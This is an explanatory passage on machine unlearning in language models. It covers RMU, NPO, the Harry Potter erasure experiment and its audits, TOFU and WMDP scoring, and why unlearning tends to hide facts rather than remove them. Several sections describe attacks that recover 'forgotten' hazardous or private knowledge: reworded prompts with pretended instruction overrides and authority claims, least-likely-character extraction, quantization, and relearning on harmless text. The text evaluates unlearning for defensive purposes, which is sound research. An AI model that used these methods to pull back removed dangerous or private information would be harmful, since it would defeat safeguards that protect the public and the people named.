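Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and works on the values that a layer computes on the way to them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the approach for knowledge useful in biological and cyber attacks. In its first version, called CUT, the original model read "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and training pushed its internal values in the direction of the difference. RMU uses a random target instead, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*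 (2025) describes. With its retain term, the loss is:

L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · average over the retain set of ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²

h_θ(x) is the list of values that the chosen layer computes for the text x, and h_0(x) is the same list in the original model. The texts x_f and x_r come from the forget set and the retain set. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far along it to push, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. On hazardous text the layer learns to output the same meaningless values whatever the question, and the later layers have little to work with. On other text, the second term keeps the values where they were.

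The developer can train only part of the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the researchers computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a model with 34 billion weights. They used biology papers and material from the code-sharing site GitHub as samples of a whole field, instead of a list of facts. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

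The direction of RMU's scrambling can affect a model's other behavior. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The resulting models still unlearned the hazardous material and also did better on a test of truthful answers. A random direction could presumably shift some other behavior that nobody thought to test.

### How hard to push, on what, and when to stop

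More forgetting usually means more lost ability, so the developer has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Deeb and Roger tuned each method for low accuracy on the forget set and, in their main comparison, accepted only settings that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy on the retained questions. This kind of rule is sensible, but it protects only what those questions cover. For Pruitt, they would have to cover other people from Duluth, since the model's knowledge of them is most likely to be damaged.

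A stronger retain loss can improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its multiplier from 0 to 2 alongside NPO, the model kept more ability and came closer to the reference model on the forgotten authors. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts inside them. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 5 improved ability further but made forgetting worse.

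The retained text is also hard to choose. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports better results with general Wikipedia text than with harmless texts from the same fields as the hazardous material, which risked teaching the model that material again. But general text does little to protect the neighboring knowledge that a company most wants to keep.

Large forget sets are harder to remove. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO with a retain loss could forget 10% of the data convincingly and keep most of the model's ability. They reached 90%, but had to raise the retain multiplier to 12. Pruitt's forget set is tiny by comparison. In case it misses a document, the company can add made-up examples, such as dozens of differently worded questions about her birthplace. According to Lizzo and Heck, forget sets written by language models have worked nearly as well as expert-curated ones for biosecurity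 and fiction.

Narrowing the target within each document also helps. Gradient ascent on the whole obituary would penalize the model for predicting every word, including "was", "born" and "in". Newer variants that Ren and colleagues call selective forgetting first pick out the passages or tokens that carry the unwanted information.

To save computing power, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Lizzo and Heck recommend over updating every weight of a large model. LoRA freezes a layer's table of weights W₀ and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. A related method first trains the model further on the unwanted material. The developer subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector", then subtracts that vector, usually scaled, from the original weights.

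Gradient ascent has to be stopped in time, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when that is. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes a rule for stopping once the model reproduces and predicts a text less well than it does an average text from a separate validation set. This rule suits removing the text of the obituary but not the birthplace, which can remain in the model in other wordings. To remove the birthplace, the company can use the comparison in its specification and stop when the model gives "Duluth" no higher probability for Pruitt than for invented Minnesotans. In the toy example, that would be after four or five updates.

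### The Harry Potter experiment

The best-known attempt at further training used substitute answers on a much larger scale. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books.

*Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs* rules out gradient ascent. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", training the model against that prediction mostly damages its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. And if the model learns not to name Ron as one of Harry's best friends, it will just name Hermione instead. The paper instead estimates, in two ways, what a model that had never trained on the books would predict at each position.

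First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Tokens whose scores rose in this "reinforced" copy are probably specific to the books. With v for the list of scores of all possible next tokens, they calculated:

v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the tokens that rose lose points. They set α to 5.

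This failed where the original model already gave "Ron" such a high probability that reinforcement changed little. So GPT-4 also picked out about 1,500 expressions particular to the books and suggested ordinary replacements. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". The original model's predictions on the translated text served as the baseline in the formula. The highest-scoring token at each position became the training target.

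In the last step, the model read the original text but had to predict the generic tokens. After a passage about Hermione and Ron, for example, it had to continue with "Jack" where the book has "Harry". This could produce sentences in which Harry introduces himself as Jon, so the method left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of replacements that had already appeared.

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. The final training took roughly 150 updates and about one hour on a single graphics processor, while pretraining the model took 184,000 processor-hours.

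To measure the result, they gave the model 300 prompts and had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the books each continuation showed. References to details unique to the books counted five times as much as general references to wizards and magic. Because GPT-4 graded unreliably, they also checked the final model's answers by hand. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 updates and to 0.007 by the 80th. The probability that the model would follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to practically zero. When asked who Harry Potter is, the trained model called him a British actor, writer and director. Scores on seven general tests fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

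The method needed both the replacements and the reinforced copy. Without the replacements, the model still failed basic prompts about Harry's best friends. Reaching the same familiarity score without the reinforced copy did more damage to the model's general abilities.

Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content, but also reported leaks. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and completed a sentence about a wizarding insult with "Mudblood". They noted that the books' many distinctive names made erasure easier and that nonfiction might be harder to erase. They released the model so that others could look for content it still recalled.

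### What the audits found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, used ten plain prompts to test whether a model's knowledge of Harry Potter had been erased. Two of the answers named Harry Potter outright, although one credited the series to Terry Pratchett and the other to Michael Scott. In a later test, Shostack mentioned a man in Britain whose life was ridiculous because his name was Harry Potter, and the model explained that he shared the name with J.K. Rowling's famous character. The ten prompts are enough to refute a claim of erasure, but they can't measure how much knowledge was left.

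Lynch and colleagues ran a more systematic audit. The unlearning held up fairly well by the original measure, which showed 77% less familiarity with Harry Potter than in the untouched Llama 2. Familiarity also stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Instructing Llama 2 to act as if it did not know Harry Potter worked less well than the unlearning.

Lynch and colleagues then asked trivia questions. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on two-choice questions and slightly better on short-answer ones. They think the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score requires the model to write the books' special terms, which the training taught it to avoid. Summaries or opening lines from the books brought some of the familiarity back, as did a little retraining. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial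 Compression* (2024) reports that a model trained to forget Harry Potter readily gave basic facts about the series when asked in Russian, so even the apparent success across languages is doubtful.

The training also damaged knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. Lynch and colleagues found that the model had become less familiar with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The general tests in the original experiment could not have detected this. Eldan and Russinovich had expected some loss of related material and assumed that developers could easily teach it to the model again.

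In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) compared several methods of removing the Harry Potter books from four models. Gradient ascent and NPO left the models almost unable to predict ordinary text, so NPO's flattening loss evidently does not guarantee a usable model. The 2023 method barely affected this ability in the three Llama models, but To and Le could still draw references to the books from models treated with it by adding automatically generated strings to the prompts.

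Researchers have since tried to make the method harder to defeat. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added a program that alters the model's internal values during training to bring back the original Harry Potter text, while the model learns not to produce it. This made the unlearning more robust without making the model worse at other topics.

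## Testing whether the information is gone

After the further training, the company's chatbot answers questions about Pruitt's birthplace with "I don't know". The model may have lost the information, or it may only have stopped giving it in reply to such questions. To find out which, a tester can ask plain questions, reword them, read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, compress the weights or train the model again. Finding no leak is weaker evidence than finding one, because nobody can try every prompt or every kind of training. But a correct answer counts as a leak only if a model that never learned the fact would be unlikely to give it, so the tester also needs a control.

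### Direct questions about invented authors

TOFU, the benchmark with 200 invented authors, includes such a control, a reference model trained without data on the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten. The tester asks the reference model and the model being tested plain questions about those authors. The tester also asks about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts to check what else the tested model has lost.

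The main score is Forget Quality, which measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the reference model on questions about the forgotten authors. For each question, software compares the probability a model assigns to false answers with the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer. Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' results. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and one near 0 means the models clearly differ. The score doesn't measure the share of facts forgotten, so a Forget Quality of 0.999 doesn't mean the model has forgotten 99.9% of them.

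*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights. Four of them (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU) train the model further. The other two change only the prompt. ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including a false answer to the question being asked, and SPUL adds a short list of trained numbers where words would normally go.

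| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leak rate with reworded questions, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

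NPO, SimNPO and AltPO do very well by this score. The two prompt-based methods' scores fall to nearly zero on the larger forget sets, although these methods did much better on the measures their developers used. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these methods fail when there is more to forget.

Part of that drop may come from the score itself, because a statistical test can detect smaller differences with more data, and 20 authors provide 400 questions while 2 provide only 40. SPUL's average result in the underlying comparison of true and false answers hardly changed, from 0.717 with 2 authors to 0.723 with 20. SPUL probably never matched the reference model well, and 40 questions were too few to show it. For the same reason, the high scores for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO on 20 authors are more reliable than their scores on 2.

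### Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the usual benchmark for dangerous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), it contains 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Ordinary models have already learned much of this material in pretraining, so developers can apply an unlearning method to them directly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and developers usually treat a fall to about that level as success.

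That target makes sense only if the model learned the answers from the texts it is supposed to forget. To check this, *SHRED* (2026) searched the benchmark's forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one of them for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model retrained without those texts could probably still answer many of the questions. A method that pushes accuracy down to 25% has also affected knowledge from outside the forget set.

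Some of the questions aren't dangerous either. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 harmless. The model in that study started at 58% accuracy. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. If it answered all 20 correctly and guessed on the rest, it would score about 37%. So a model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge should score somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing.

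A score far below the 25% expected from guessing may mean that the model often fails to pick an answer, even if it still has the information. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) applied LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to a version of Llama 3. The model then scored 1.0% on the cybersecurity questions, mostly because it picked one of the four options on only about 2% of them. When it did pick one, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the original model.

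### Reworded questions

Gupta and colleagues then tested the four further-training methods with prompts designed to get around the unlearning. They used the smallest forget set, 40 questions about two authors, because the procedure takes a lot of computing. A second model rewrote each question in eight styles, which included role-play, claims of special authority, pretended overrides of the model's instructions, rephrased questions and texts for the model to complete. If a prompt failed, the program revised it and tried again. A third model, the judge, compared each response with the correct answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

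By this measure, models treated with the four methods leaked the information in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, not far below the 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Prompts that claimed authority or pretended to override instructions recovered it most often, in 82.5% to 90% of tests, and multiple-choice questions least often, in 45% to 70%. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a November 30 post about the study, describes the result as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

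The gap is probably real, but the percentages are not very reliable. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had missed one correct answer, which scored 0.190, and had counted two false answers as leaks. In one of these, a model trained with SimNPO described an invented author's parents as an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the response 0.739. Raising the threshold would not solve this, because several real leaks in the sample scored lower. Ten hand-picked examples are also too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

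They also defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (r = 0.924) with a measure of shared wording. This is weak support, because a false answer can share most of its wording with the true one. The false answer about the parents, for example, contains 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the same order.

A bigger problem is that the study did not run the same prompts on a model that had never seen the two authors. In the study's own example of the danger, SimNPO had a Forget Quality of 0.999, yet the model still said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City when a prompt claimed an academic purpose. "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model with no information about this author might well give the same answer. Another leak in the hand-checked sample was that the same author is male.

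Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% comes from memory. If a model never trained on the information scored 10% with this judge, 81% of the gap between that score and the full-knowledge score of 87.5% would remain after NPO, since (72.8 − 10) / (87.5 − 10) = 0.81. If it scored 60%, only 47% of the gap would remain.

But guessing can't explain every correct answer. A model trained with AltPO correctly credited the same author with the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. A model trained with NPO repeated a 27-word sentence about another author's parents word for word. Neither prompt contained the answer, so at least some of the information survived methods with a Forget Quality of 0.919.

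The technique came from *REBEL*, in which Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on 20 TOFU authors. At most 4.75% of the facts leaked in response to plain questions. After a search through up to 4,220 prompts per fact, between 8.25% and 60% leaked, depending on the method. Repeated sampling alone also increased leakage. For SimNPO, the rate was 2% with plain questions and 45.25% when the researchers sampled a thousand answers to an adversarial prompt. The rates in the later study are even higher, which is another reason to suspect a lenient judge, although the models and forget sets differed.

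Rybak and colleagues gave their prompt-writing model the correct answer, so its prompts could contain hints. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, they also gave it the probability of each option, and its prompts produced the right letter for up to 93% of the questions. A long enough search of this kind might produce the right letter even from a model without the knowledge. Running the successful prompts on such a model would test this.

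Simpler changes can also raise scores. When Doshi and Cooper Stickland put five solved chemistry questions before each biology question, one model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, clearly above chance but below the original model's 69.6%. Their most striking figure, a 1,750% increase, came from translating the questions into Farsi for the model that almost never chose a letter. Its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing.

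When Gupta and colleagues translated plain TOFU questions into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. But they identified leaks by shared wording instead of using the judge, and they had not checked the threshold against human ratings. If the model answered in Arabic and the software compared the answer with an English sentence, even a correct answer would have scored close to zero. That would fit the leak rates, which were 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

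In Pruitt's case, asking reworded questions is a reasonable way to test whether the information stays suppressed for ordinary chatbot users. The company's specification already requires a comparison with 50 invented Minnesotans, and the company should use the same adversarial prompts to ask about them. It should count an answer as a leak only if the answer names Duluth, which is easier to check than a sentence about someone's writing style.

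### Output probabilities

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can see how likely it was to give other answers, as well as the answer it gave. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures come from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probability of each answer's full text. In this test, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered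 correctly. A model that had lost the knowledge should do this only about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more where the wrong options are implausible.

A correct answer can also stand out because it is too improbable. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models until both could recite all these details, then applied five unlearning methods. After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, one model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense, and forgetting scored 100% on the researchers' measure.

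Hu and colleagues then gave the model the question and the beginning of the answer. At each position, they took the character the model rated least likely among those that could come next in a postcode. This recovered about 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because the score counts matching characters and the test covered only five people's postcodes, with four questions about each. But the control is convincing, because the same procedure recovered no postcodes or insurance numbers from a model they had trained on everything except the forget set.

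In the toy example of gradient ascent, "Duluth" has a probability of 0.02% after ten updates, while "Fargo" and "Chicago" have about 50% each. Anyone who sees these numbers can pick out "Duluth" as the answer someone trained the model to avoid.

Training a model to refuse left even clearer traces of the information. When Hu and colleagues asked for years of birth normally, the measure of forgetting was 82%. It fell to 3% when they allowed only digits that could form a valid year and took the most likely ones. The model still had the right year and had learned to refuse instead of giving it. NPO resisted extraction better. Taking the most likely character at each position recovered little, but the model's top candidates were still closer to the true postcodes and insurance numbers than random guesses were.

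Finding the least likely character requires the probabilities of all plausible tokens. Customers of a service that shows only the few most likely tokens could not find it, but the company's own testers and anyone with an open-weight model could. In Pruitt's case, the company should therefore set a lower limit as well as an upper one on the probability of "Duluth", which should be about as high for her as for the invented Minnesotans.

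Membership inference, a related test, uses the probabilities to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. It could provide evidence about the obituary, but Deeb and Roger point out that it doesn't measure whether the model lacks a fact.

Even normal-looking probabilities don't prove removal. They describe the model's response to one prompt, and the next prompt may give a different result.

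### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often do this. It can accidentally undo unlearning, because further training usually changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase such small changes.

Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 would instead become a larger one, from 0.5 to 0.6. Whether quantization undoes the unlearning depends on how many weights cross a rounding boundary and how much those weights matter.

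Earlier research cited by Hu and colleagues found that quantization could bring back part of the knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned. When Hu and colleagues tested quantization alone on private data they had invented, it recovered little. Combining it with the search through likely or unlikely characters recovered more, but the search contributed far more than quantization did.

The test takes little compute, and a positive result is easy to interpret because rounding the weights can't add information about Pruitt. If the compressed model outputs Duluth much more often for her than for the invented Minnesotans, the birthplace must have been in the weights before compression. If it doesn't, the company has learned only that this amount of rounding did not bring the birthplace back. The company should still run the test before releasing any weights, and at each level of compression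 that users are likely to choose.

### Relearning

In the simplest relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and count how many updates it needs to recall them. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline. If the model answers "Duluth" after 20 updates, it may have retained the fact all along or learned it from the test's training.

Training an unlearned model on unrelated text can test whether information remains, with little risk of teaching it again. Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web pages for 1,000 updates. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned to between 65.7% and 72.7%, compared with 66.3% and 71.0% for the two original models. In most cases, 100 updates were enough. So little general text is unlikely to have taught the models that much biology.

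Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test, starting from a definition of what it means to remove a fact. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. It is zero if the weights after unlearning don't help at all in working out the answer. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Likewise, if Pruitt had been born in Fargo and all four documents had said so, the company should have ended up with the same kind of model. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could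 realistically guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can directly measure whether information is gone from a large model, since that would mean training many models on different versions of the facts. Deeb and Roger estimate it by randomly splitting the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, T and V. After unlearning, they train the model on T and test it on V. They choose the facts so that knowing those in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. If accuracy on V rises, the training has therefore reversed whatever was hiding facts the model still held.

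To use this method, the company needs more than one forgotten fact. It could make a test copy of its model unlearn the birthplaces of Pruitt and 499 other people, train the copy on 400 of those birthplaces and ask it four-choice questions about the other 100. Siblings would have to be in the same group because they are often born in the same city.

Suppose that the unlearned copy gets 30 of the 100 questions right at first and 63 after the training. The company also gives the original model the same training, and it gets 70 right. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's, both measured after this training:

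63 / 70 = 90%

A model that only guesses would still get about 25 right, for a recovery rate of 36%. To correct for guessing, the company could subtract 25 from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 38 / 45, or 84%. In this example the unlearning hid most of the information.

Deeb and Roger's own results are similar. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. The facts came from pretraining and included the years of major 20th-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP. They removed many of the WMDP questions because some tested skills and others relied on the same piece of information. Each test used 628 facts for training and 157 for scoring. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retained questions by no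 more than 5%.

Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained questions to 25%, the model could still recover most of the forgotten years. A model that another research group had trained specifically to resist further fine-tuning recovered as much as the original model after a longer search for suitable training settings.

The results differed for facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but stayed below 35% for the other two methods, not far above what guessing would produce. As a control, they gave the same training to a model with no earlier training on these people, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easier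 to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset.

This is a serious problem for TOFU because models also learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning. A method that removes this information may fail on a fact like Pruitt's birthplace, which the model learned during pretraining. However, the postcodes that Hu and colleagues recovered were also added late in training, and gradient difference was one of the methods that failed to remove them. The models and data were different, but the contrast suggests that retraining can miss information that the output probabilities reveal.

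Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If a model hid each fact in a different way, training on one group of facts might not bring back the other. They tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays and keep others, but accuracy on the hidden birthdays still rose from 35% to 83%. They are unsure how well this artificial setup represents natural ones. Their test also doesn't work for general abilities such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

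The result of a relearning test also depends on the state of the model before the test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests on four models and measured recovery as the absolute gain in accuracy. Models that the unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, because they had nothing to regain. Three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been badly damaged also gained almost nothing, at most 1.2 percentage points, because they still worked poorly after the test. But Zephyr-7B, which was badly damaged by gradient ascent, regained 16.5 points on the forgotten material, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, unless the model had clearly lost the facts before the test and still worked well otherwise.

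The company still needs to run the prompt tests even if its model does well in relearning tests, because Rybak and colleagues found that a model's behavior in relearning tests only weakly predicted how much their adversarial prompts could extract from it.

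## Why further training tends to hide information

Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88%, which means most of the facts from pretraining were still in the weights after unlearning. Researchers have proposed several overlapping and largely compatible explanations for why further training leaves them there.

### The loss scores only the answers

The forget losses in gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods depend only on the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. Many settings of the weights produce the same probabilities and therefore the same loss. RMU's loss depends instead on the activations at one layer, but many settings of the weights before that layer can likewise produce the same activations.

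Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the birthplaces of Pruitt and 499 other people. In a simplified model, the score for each person's true birthplace is m − s, where m is the strength of the model's memory of that birthplace and s is a single suppressor that acts on all 500 questions and nothing else. Each person has a separate m. At first every m is 2.08 and s is 0, so "Duluth" gets 80%, as in the earlier example. The developer wants each score to be 0, which would give "Duluth", "Fargo" and "Chicago" one third each. Training could get there by setting every m to 0, which would remove the information, or by raising s to 2.08, which would only hide it. The forget loss and the retain loss would be the same either way.

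Gradient ascent strongly favors hiding here. Each m affects one question and s affects all 500, so if the loss is an average over the questions, each update moves s 500 times as far as any m. When the score reaches 0, s has risen to about 2.076, and each m has fallen only from 2.08 to 2.076. A penalty for moving far from the original weights would also favor hiding, because moving one number is a smaller change than moving 500. If someone then trains the model on 400 of the birthplaces again, s falls for the same reason it rose, and the other 100 birthplaces return too.

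A real model has no single number like s. Whether something in its weights works in a similar way is a matter for experiments.

### A thin layer of change

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually adds a small change, which they called a wrapper, on top of abilities that stay intact. They trained a small language model on strings of letters to do tasks such as counting how often "a" occurs, then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some runs, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could count the a's and add one. It then did badly at counting "a", but if the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) had been small during fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 of the model's neurons, its individual computing units, brought the ability back. Deleting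 so few neurons could hardly have taught the model to count, so the ability had probably survived fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned models trained on simple English stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The first step often failed, and some models still put twists in more than half of their stories. The fairest comparison is between the two versions that had fallen to twists in 12% of their stories and a control model that started at 12% because its pretraining data contained no twists. After 30 updates of retraining, the two versions put twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 updates, the two versions reached 81% and 69%, and the control 44%. The old ability evidently helped the two versions relearn, but these are small models, and larger learning rates sometimes did change the underlying computation.

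*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applied unlearning methods to networks small enough for a person to read their weights. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", in which each bracket stood for one piece of knowledge. Gradient ascent made the network stop recognizing one bracket, but the pattern of weights that encoded it hardly changed. On a scale where 0 means an identical pattern and 1 an unrelated one, the average difference was at most 0.002.

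Training on the other brackets alone then brought back the missing one in 46% of runs within 60 passes through the data. With task vectors, the method that subtracts a learned change from the weights, it did so in 83% of runs. On average, at least 91% of the weights' movement was along the line of the original erasure, rather than in random directions.

The revival measure counts correct detections but not false alarms, so a network that had learned to report a detection for every input would also pass. But a fresh network first trained to imitate the original on the other brackets never passed after the same training, so it is less likely that indiscriminate detection explains the revival.

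### Changes that relearning easily reverses

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, a layer of this model outputs 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most of the variation between points lies along a few directions, called the dominant components, and the remaining directions are called the minor components.

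Xiao and colleagues measured how far the points moved along each direction during unlearning, and how far relearning reversed that movement. Gradient ascent moved the points mainly along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of this movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components. The pattern was similar with NPO and RMU, with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

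The dominant components carry what many texts have in common, so corrections from different texts add up along them, much as 500 questions all push on s in the simplified model. In the theory that Xiao and colleagues propose, the fraction of a change that T relearning updates reverse is about

1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula, changes along minor components only buy time, because the fraction approaches 1 as T grows. Xiao and colleagues argue that even long training would not rebuild the minor components, since corrections from different texts cancel out along them. The theory treats the model as roughly linear, which is reasonable only for small changes, so the measurements are better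 evidence than the formula.

Facts about unrelated people and things can share directions too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing one fact can therefore damage another, and that simply restoring the damaged fact can revive the removed one. If the company repairs its model's knowledge of another Minnesotan after the unlearning, it should rerun the tests for Pruitt.

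Another explanation, given in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), is that NPO leaves a model at a "sharp" minimum, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting. The proposed fix, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), trains the model so that the information stays forgotten even after the small weight change that would do the most to restore it.

### Harmless text with familiar sentences

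Training on harmless text can bring forgotten content back. Earlier research on the BLUR benchmark concluded that text on the same topic as the forgotten content works best. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this comparison was flawed because the datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about Harry.

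Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence structure mattered more. They took a version of Llama-2-7b that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth, or similar details, and asked for the full name. The researchers then trained the model for up to 47 updates on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but for authors the model was supposed to remember.

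After 50 updates of gradient ascent, training the model on questions about the forgotten authors did not bring any names back, but training it on questions about other authors' names did so within a few updates. The control is convincing because a model that had never trained on the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of training.

The proposed reason is that most of an answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is a stock phrase, and gradient ascent suppressed the stock phrases more than the names. Training on other authors restored the phrases, and with them the model could produce the names again.

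Sentence structure explains the TOFU result well, but the filler text less well. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by how many single-character edits turn one sentence into another, which is a poor measure of grammatical similarity. The mock-Latin filler scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, and the passages about Harry scored 0.19. The filler probably worked because almost any training can disturb a shallow change.

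Their remedy is to reword the forget set before unlearning. After GPT-4o paraphrased the questions into different structures, 50 updates of gradient ascent were enough to keep the names from returning in the same test. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16, though neither score is good.

The company therefore has another reason to use many different wordings for Pruitt's birthplace. A customer who fine-tunes the model on thousands of harmless questions of the form "Where was this person born?" could also make it answer "Duluth" again without meaning to. Checking the customer's data for Pruitt's name would not catch this.

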